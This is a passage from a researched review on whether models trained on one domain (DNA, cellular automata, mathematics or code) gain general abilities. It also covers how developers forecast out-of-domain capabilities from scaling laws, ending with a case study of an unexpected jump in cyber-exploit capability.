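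Each puzzle was a hidden rule that turned one string of eight bits into another. The 100 rules combined simple operations such as flipping bits, shifting or reversing the string, blanking out part of it, and reporting whether it had more ones or zeros. Breslow and colleagues wrote 0 and 1 as two randomly chosen nucleotides for Evo2 and as two randomly chosen digits for Qwen3, so that both model families could read the same puzzles. With 0 as A and 1 as C, for example, 01011100 becomes ACACCCAA. The prompt held 1 to 128 examples of inputs and outputs, followed by a new input. An answer counted only if all eight bits were right.

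In both families, each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models solved more than 40 per cent of the puzzles and the largest Qwen3 model almost 35 per cent. A baseline that always gives the most common answer in the prompt did not improve with more examples. The largest Evo2 model was reliably better than this baseline from 16 examples on and the smallest from 64, although both did far worse than it with a single example.

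The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the rules where the largest models differed most, with 128 examples in the prompt.

| Rule | Evo2, 40 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Flip every bit | 62.5 | 0 |
| Flip every bit, then blank out the left half | 87.5 | 25 |
| Copy the last bit to every position, then shift right | 50 | 100 |

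These scores come from eight trials per rule, so each trial counts for 12.5 points. Qwen3 also did better on rules that depend on the number of ones. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo2 may be weak at shifts because mutations that shift a DNA sequence are so damaging that they rarely survive. If so, the training domain influenced the kinds of rule the model could learn.

The comparison doesn't show that genome models are better at in-context learning than language models. Evo2 was trained on long sequences of just four letters, while Qwen3's training data rarely included long runs of arbitrary digits. Qwen3's scores rose sharply when the prompts used actual zeros and ones, and it could easily learn to copy a string when arrows and line breaks marked the examples. Breslow and colleagues therefore present the result only as proof that Evo2 can learn in context. Evo2 also has a different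 architecture, which combines attention, the core operation of a transformer, with convolutional layers.

### What the puzzles can establish

In-context learning evidently doesn't require training on language, but it is less clear how general this ability is in Evo2. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and a prompt with 128 examples contains half of them. A new string therefore has, on average, about four examples in the prompt that differ from it by a single bit. Copying the answer from one of these examples is right at least three times in four if the rule depends on only two of the eight bits, and at least half the time if it depends on four.

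Evo2's accuracy was above 40 per cent on rules that depend on four bits, but copying from similar examples could account for much of it. The baseline, which always gives the most common answer, doesn't test for this. Copying cannot explain the result for flipping every bit, because an answer copied from a string that differs by one bit always has one bit wrong. Evo2 was right five times out of eight on that rule, while a random guess would be right once in 256. So it did infer some rules, although a rule that treats every position alike is one of the simplest to infer.

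The effect of model size favours the sceptics. Evo2 improved clearly between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but the 7-billion and 40-billion models performed almost identically, even though the larger took about 22 times as much compute to train. Both scored a little over 40 per cent, so they had plenty of room to improve. Dai and Zheng's theory predicts this if the 7-billion model had already learned the general skills that DNA can teach. Qwen3, whose training text is far more varied, kept improving with size. But tests of three model sizes on one set of puzzles can't settle the matter, and the unfamiliar encoding may have held back the two larger Evo2 models.

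The puzzles are a weak test of the other two abilities. Many of the rules combine two operations, which is a very short chain of inference, and none requires knowledge of the world. In a separate test on real DNA, Evo2 also learned from examples to recognize promoters, the stretches where the copying of a gene begins, but DNA is the domain it was trained on.

### Training on artificial data

Artificial data allow a stricter test, because researchers can be sure that the target domain is absent from the training data. In the narrowest case, Zhang and colleagues trained models of the GPT-2 type on elementary cellular automata, using a single rule for each model. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Some soon produce a uniform row, others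 produce repeating patterns, and a few produce complex structures. One of these few, Rule 110, can in principle carry out any computation.

The researchers then froze each model and trained only new input and output layers to solve two kinds of puzzle about coloured shapes and to predict moves in chess games between strong players. Almost all the models eventually solved the puzzles, so the researchers compared how quickly they reached 80 per cent accuracy. Models trained on more complex rules generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better. Models trained on some of the most chaotic rules did poorly at chess and at the harder puzzles, probably because their training data had little structure to learn.

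Models trained on complex rules also paid more attention to earlier rows, although the current row is enough to predict the next one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that these models developed more general ways of processing sequences, which would make them easier to reuse. However, the frozen models could not do the new tasks without new layers trained on shapes or chess. The results therefore concern how useful a narrow model is as a starting point for fine-tuning, not what it can do on its own.

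Bloem used more varied data, which he made by passing random characters through small neural networks with random parameters and feeding some of the output through further random networks. He trained transformers on about 20 million of the resulting sequences. Without any fine-tuning, these models predicted text from Wikipedia, a German book and program code better than a simple method that counts which characters have followed which in the same prompt, and larger models did better. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia or on the Linux source code, a pretrained model reached about the same loss as one trained from scratch, but about a million sequences sooner.

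The same models did worse than the counting method on most of the artificial tests. One test they failed consisted of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse order, over and over. Bloem notes that a truly universal model would have no trouble with this and calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement for his current method.

Cowsik and colleagues replaced the random source with one that adapts to the model. They train two transformers, a generator and a learner, starting from random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can express any computation, and the learner trains to predict the bytes that the programs print. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for programs whose output would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. Pure noise and patterns the learner has already mastered should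 both earn little reward, because the learner has nothing to learn from either.

As compute grew, the learner's loss on web text, images, speech, music, program code and DNA fell as a power law towards a fitted floor, although it had trained on none of them. On web text, the exponent was 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in published fits for models trained on text. The larger exponent doesn't mean that the learner predicted text as well as those models, because the researchers' theory implies a higher floor for a model that has seen no natural data. The researchers chose some training settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA, so the experiment used a little information about these two domains.

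The learner also picked up tasks from examples in its prompt. With enough examples, it almost always succeeded at reversing strings, looking up a stored item and following the operations of a simple memory stack. When the examples showed two numbers and their sum, it first produced common bytes, then copied earlier ones. It added the lower four bits correctly after about four examples, and the upper four as well after about eight. These stages are clearer evidence of a rule worked out in steps than the average scores on the Evo2 puzzles.

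In this study, learners trained on programs drawn at random from the same language improved much more slowly than the self-play models and showed little in-context learning. Learners trained on random grammars, which produce nested, sentence-like structures, did better than the self-play models on text and code but substantially worse on images, music and speech. They could look up stored items in a prompt but did poorly on the other five in-context tasks. Training on one kind of structure therefore gave skills suited mainly to that kind of structure. The skills that transferred widely came from a source that kept producing new patterns, which is hard to call a single domain.

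The benefit was smaller once real data became available. Cowsik and colleagues continued training a learner with 24.4 million parameters on natural data. It converged after 320 million tokens of audio, while an untrained model of the same size needed 496 million. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. By the end, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, far fewer than Evo2, so these results don't show whether the gains would continue at larger sizes.

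### Models trained on mathematics or code alone

The best evidence on multi-step inference comes from mathematics and programming. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained models from random parameters on datasets that developers normally use to fine-tune pretrained models. One had about 3.2 million mathematics questions with answers, and the other had about 2.6 million programming questions with answers in Python or C++. The makers of both datasets had removed questions that closely resembled the tests.

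A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the mathematics data solved 43 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024. A 14-billion-parameter model trained only on the programming data solved 51 per cent of one set of LiveCodeBench problems. Pretrained models fine-tuned on the same data scored 8 to 20 points higher. At 1.5 billion parameters, the pretrained model solved 90 per cent of MATH500, while the model without pretraining solved more than 70 per cent. So a model can learn to reason through many steps in one field without training on the rest of the web.

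The questions and worked answers used to train specialist models in mathematics or code are largely ordinary English, so these models are specialized in subject matter but not in language. Developers also often have a general-purpose language model write the answers, in which case the specialist learns to imitate the reasoning of a model with very broad training. Experiments with these models therefore don't show that mathematics by itself teaches reasoning.

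An appendix to the paper reports that models trained from scratch on only mathematics or only competitive programming failed to generalize to the other domain. This is better evidence about general reasoning than the high scores, because the two domains are closely related and both datasets contain English explanations. If the ability to reason in long chains doesn't carry over between them, it seems unlikely to carry over from DNA.

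Results from released code models are even harder to interpret. *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of StarCoder with two versions of Code Llama, found that all three did much worse on school mathematics problems than on the other general benchmarks. But Code Llama was trained on a great deal of ordinary text before it was specialized for code. Only StarCoder comes close to having been trained on code alone, and its data included software documentation.

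Code collections contain a lot of natural language besides the comments inside programs. *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a "code" corpus of 6 trillion tokens. The corpus includes about 100 billion tokens of code changes with programmers' descriptions of them, as well as web pages about code, such as documentation and forum discussions. In a test, the classifier that selected these pages found 99 per cent of the relevant ones, but only 45 per cent of the pages it selected were related to code. Later filters removed some of the rest. If such a model answers general questions well, that is only weak evidence that programs teach general knowledge.

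### An experiment that would decide the matter

Evo2-40B is the largest single-domain model in these studies. It took almost four times as much compute to train as Chinchilla (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), but Breslow and colleagues compare its scale to that of mid-sized language models, well short of the frontier. A decisive experiment would be to train models of several sizes, up to that frontier, on one domain that contains no language. DNA or chess moves would be suitable, as would code if researchers first removed its comments and replaced its descriptive names.

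The models would need three tests. For in-context learning, the puzzles should be impossible to solve by copying from similar examples. For multi-step inference, the number of operations in each rule should increase until the models fail, to show whether larger models manage longer chains. Testing knowledge of the world would require fine-tuning, because a model trained on DNA can't be expected to understand a question. Researchers would fine-tune each model on a limited amount of English and measure the effective data transferred from its own domain, as in the 2021 study.

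The last test could begin now with the three Evo2 models, whose byte-level vocabulary can already represent English letters. If the effective data transferred from DNA to English rose steadily with model size, that would support the idea that prediction builds general machinery. If it stayed the same between 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, as accuracy on the puzzles did, the extra capacity probably went into the details of genomes. Models pretrained on artificial data like that of Cowsik and colleagues would be a useful control, because they would show how much of any gain was specific to DNA and how much came from practice at predicting any structured sequence.

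Fine-tuning would also test the claim about facts more precisely. A genome model can't name the capital of France before it is trained on any English, but it might need fewer mentions of a fact to learn it than an untrained model. Researchers could insert invented facts into the English text a fixed number of times, then test both models on them.

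## Can a specialist's out-of-domain abilities be forecast before training?

A developer planning a large specialist model would like to know what it will be able to do outside its field before paying for training. Developers usually train smaller versions, test them outside that field and extrapolate.

### The procedure and its errors

The developer first fixes the training data and the recipe, then trains a few small models that differ only in scale. Each takes the same out-of-domain tests, without any fine-tuning. For a model trained on code, one test might be its loss on medical articles. The developer fits a curve to the losses on each test, the simplest being

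L = E + A·C^(-a)

C is the training compute, a sets how quickly the loss falls, and E is the loss the model would approach with unlimited compute. Because the model trains only on code, E can be far above the loss of an ideal predictor of medical text. The developer then uses the curve to predict the loss at the planned compute and, before committing to the full run, checks the curve against a model larger than any used to fit it. The 2021 extrapolation to a model of GPT-3's size was not checked this way.

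Suppose three small models used 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and had losses of 4.51, 3.58 and 3.00 on medical articles. A curve with a floor of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.20 fits all three. At 100,000 units, a thousand times the largest model's compute, the curve gives a loss of 2.25. The table shows how an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes this forecast.

| Fitted exponent | Forecast if the floor is known to be 2.0 | Fitted floor if it is not known | Forecast with the fitted floor |
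|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.02 |
| 0.20 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.18 | 2.30 | 2.43 |

If the developer knows the floor, the error changes the part of the loss above it by a factor of 1000^0.05, or 1.41. Usually the developer has to estimate the floor from the same three models, which makes the forecast error larger and reverses its direction. This happens because a smaller exponent fits the points only with a lower floor, and the floor matters more far from the data. Raising the middle model's loss by only 0.04, about 1 per cent, is enough to lower the fitted exponent from 0.20 to 0.15.

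The error is more serious for forecasting the scale at which a model will cross a threshold. Even with a known loss floor, the model would reach a loss of 2.25 at about 25,000 units if the true exponent were 0.25, and at 1 million units if it were 0.15. Hamidieh and colleagues give typical exponents of about 0.20 for data and 0.06 for model size, so an error of 0.05 is a quarter of the data exponent and most of the model-size exponent.

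Small models are prone to such errors because their results depend heavily on hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) fitted the usual scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. They conclude that scaling laws hold for very small models, but that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

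### Predicting one domain's loss from another's

Because losses in different domains are related, a forecast can need fewer training runs. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 88 models on each of six datasets, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters per model. One dataset, StarCoder, was entirely code, while others, such as the web collection FineWeb, had little or no code. To test extrapolation, they also trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each dataset, using about 20 times the compute of the largest runs used for fitting.

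They found that a model's loss on a target domain follows its loss on its own training domain, the source:

L_target = K·(L_source - E_source)^κ + E_target|source

E_source is the floor of the loss on the source domain, and E_target|source is the floor on the target for a model trained only on the source. K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, each fall in the source loss brings a proportional fall in the target loss. If κ is above 1, the same fall in the source loss lowers the target loss by less as the model improves. With K = 1 and κ = 1.5, for example, lowering the source loss by 0.2 lowers the target loss by 0.25 when the source loss starts 0.8 above its floor, but by only 0.16 when it starts 0.4 above.

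κ was close to 1 for many pairs of datasets, but it was clearly above 1 for transfer from text with little code to StarCoder, so learning to predict English better eventually did little for code. Models trained on another dataset could also have a much higher loss floor than models trained on the target itself, even when both datasets were general mixtures that seemed alike. This fits the medical filtering experiments, in which models trained without medical text kept getting better at predicting it but fell further behind models trained with it.

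On multiple-choice tests, κ was usually below 1, so each further drop in source loss brought a larger gain. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that these tests resemble rare parts of the training data, which only larger or longer-trained models learn. Extrapolating in a straight line from small models' results would therefore underestimate the spillover in larger models.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues then tried to predict the 3.3-billion-parameter models' losses on these tests from eight small runs on the same dataset. One method extrapolated an ordinary scaling law from the eight runs. Another also used a large model already trained on FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages, and related its training loss to the new models' test losses. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true loss, over five training datasets including StarCoder. HellaSwag is a test of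 choosing the most sensible ending to a passage.

| Test | Eight small runs alone | With a large general model as well | Assuming the same loss as the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2.1 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| MMLU, humanities | 4.7 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 7.6 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 16.8 | 10.2 | 24.8 |

These small errors in forecast loss correspond to large differences in compute. In the worked example, a forecast 5 per cent too high equals the loss the specialist would reach with about a sixth of the planned compute.

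The method can't predict spillover into a domain that nobody has measured, because K and the floor both come from testing small models on the target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that poor estimates of the floor cause most of the failures. They did no fine-tuning, so the forecasts don't cover what a specialist could learn from a small amount of target data.

### Emergent abilities

A loss of 2.25 on medical articles doesn't show whether a model can pass a medical exam. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly above a certain scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a modular arithmetic test in which small models failed and accuracy began to rise abruptly after about 10^22 operations of training compute. If a specialist's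 out-of-domain abilities appeared this way, we couldn't forecast them from smaller specialists.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its score goes from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 per cent. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes both papers, the loss and the probability of individual tokens change smoothly where accuracy jumps.

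This explanation covers many cases but probably not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes later work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when the score is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length, change abruptly at the same point, and interprets this as a sign of a real reorganization. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves allowed that some jumps might be real.

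By 2025 and 2026 the dispute had become largely a practical one about how often researchers can predict large models' scores from small ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) argues that they can't when the scaling curve has a break, because the trend among small models doesn't hold for large ones. It cites an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses 130 experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters to fit a law that predicts scores on twelve benchmarks directly from the training budget.

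Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that scores on some tasks rise steadily while others level off or get worse, so no single formula fits them all. They instead trained a neural network on the results of public models to extrapolate scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for the usual S-shaped curve.

Lourie and colleagues rely on work from 2025 in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities if they had the same pretraining loss, whatever their size or architecture. A code specialist trains on different data, so the relation between loss and exam scores in general models may not hold for it. The developer has to measure that relation again on small specialists.

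### Public models in place of new training runs

Most researchers can't afford to train a whole series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first alone, which is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, for nearly 80 per cent. They used these combinations as a measure of capability, S, in two equations:

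S = θ·log C + ν

log(p/(1 - p)) = β·S + α

C is the training compute and p is the accuracy on a new test. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently one family of models turns compute into capability. The constants β and α depend on the new test and are the same for every family, so researchers can fit the second equation to all the public models at once.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the performance of the 30 larger ones. They included four tasks that the 2022 paper had called emergent, among them three-digit subtraction and questions in Persian, and used a lower compute cutoff for the arithmetic tasks. Accuracy followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and results from models only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict when it would rise. The earlier plots had only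 about five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, which can make such a curve look like a jump. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and found that they held for 20 models collected by September, including a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that one benchmark can predict another, but S comes from testing a finished model. To forecast a specialist before training it, a developer must first extrapolate S from smaller specialists in the same family. Some of the public models were built for code, but most were trained on broad text, so the three capability scores derived from them may describe a genome model badly.

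Post-training adds another source of error to the forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models with similar pretraining compute performed very differently after post-training. It also cites work showing that training on the test tasks can make scores look more predictable.

### Written answers and scores of zero

Most of this research used multiple-choice tests, which are easier to forecast than tasks in which the model writes its own answer. One 2024 study of 46 tasks included none of the second kind, according to Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They tested the Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. Their measure was the pass rate, the chance of solving a problem at least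 once in k attempts, and they fitted

-log(pass rate) = E_0 + C_0·C^(-α)

with separate constants for each k. They then hid the most expensive model and predicted its GSM8K result from cheaper ones. The forecast was reliable only if the cheaper models came within about a factor of 100 of its compute. For small k, the error then levelled off at about 10 per cent of the logarithm. If the true pass rate were 5 per cent, an error of that size would put the forecast at 3.7 or 6.7 per cent.

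More attempts make small models less likely to score zero, but they did not let the forecast reach further. Even with 10,000 attempts, the smaller models needed training compute within a factor of about 30 of the target's. The probability a model gives to a correct worked solution was a more stable predictor, and it is above zero even for a model that never solves the problem. The constants relating this probability to the pass rate settled with models trained on about 100,000 times less compute than the target. However, a developer would still have to forecast the target's probability before training the model.

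van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the tests easier until small models could score on them. They showed the model part of a correct solution, or all of it with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influenced each token that the tested model wrote. They fitted one S-shaped curve to model size and amount of help together, then read off the prediction for a large model with no help.

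Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Without hints, the models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 operations of training compute. With half the words in a solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7 per cent. Using the stronger model's hints and only models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute, 25.9 per cent, to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced the error by only one point.

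Across several model families and three benchmarks, forecasts made using hints had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method. The main comparisons exclude cases in which every model scored above zero without help, where an ordinary curve should do better. The models were all general-purpose and could read the hints. The method might work for a code specialist tested on mathematics, but a DNA model can't use a partial solution written in English.

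### A frontier case

All these methods predict results on tests already chosen, so a developer can't extrapolate an ability that nobody measured in the small models. Some developers discover new abilities only after training. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is a well-documented example.

Mythos Preview is very good at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to attack it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in the Anthropic report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, its predecessor, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so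 181 times. In another test, on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 caused only one crash of even middling severity.

The previous month, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that its success rate at writing exploits unaided was near zero. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, also from Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the new model a step-change and say they worried most about its ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

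If Anthropic's account is right, this is spillover, because the company was not aiming for the ability. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because a general model's training data almost certainly includes security articles and published exploits, and nobody has trained a version without them. The account also comes from the developer, and outsiders can't check what the training rewarded. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers call any ability a model wasn't explicitly trained for "emergent". That is different from claiming that the ability jumps suddenly with scale. Anthropic's tests compare only two models, so they can't show whether the ability improves smoothly with compute.

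The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, so this domain had a trend to compare new models with. AISI tracks the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). These rates imply annual growth of 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

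Two models exceeded AISI's trend within months, in a field the government institute was watching closely. AISI says it is unclear whether this is a faster trend or an isolated break. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests can't show how far above the trend it is. The trend tracks the best models by date, not by compute or training data, and AISI says it is not a prediction. A later version of Mythos Preview did better than an earlier one and was the first model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks on industrial-style networks.

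Mythos Preview is a general model, so the case is only indirect evidence about specialists. It is most relevant to a specialist in software, because exploits are code and the skills needed to fix a flaw overlap with those needed to exploit it. It gives no reason to expect the same jump in a protein model's legal reasoning.

### What developers can forecast now

A developer can forecast a specialist's loss on a chosen out-of-domain test if small models trained on the same data have been tested on it. The error is likely to be between 2 and 17 per cent when extrapolating to 20 times the compute. For benchmarks that small models already partly solve, it is reasonable to forecast across a roughly 100-fold increase in compute, though the evidence comes from general models. Where small models score zero, forecasts from hinted tests have a median error of 4.3 points in general models, but nobody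 has yet shown that this holds for a specialist. Synergy coefficients from public models can suggest which of two mixtures will do better on a benchmark, but not by how much.

Developers can't yet forecast spillover into a domain they haven't tested. Some of these studies forecast the scores of instruction-tuned models, but they extrapolate from weaker instruction-tuned models. None predicts how later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning would change a specialist's abilities outside its field. A thousandfold extrapolation of the loss is also too uncertain to rule out a dangerous ability. A developer can shorten the extrapolation by training models at intermediate scales, testing each one and refitting the curve before going further. New out-of-domain tests at each stage could also reveal abilities the developer had not thought to look for.
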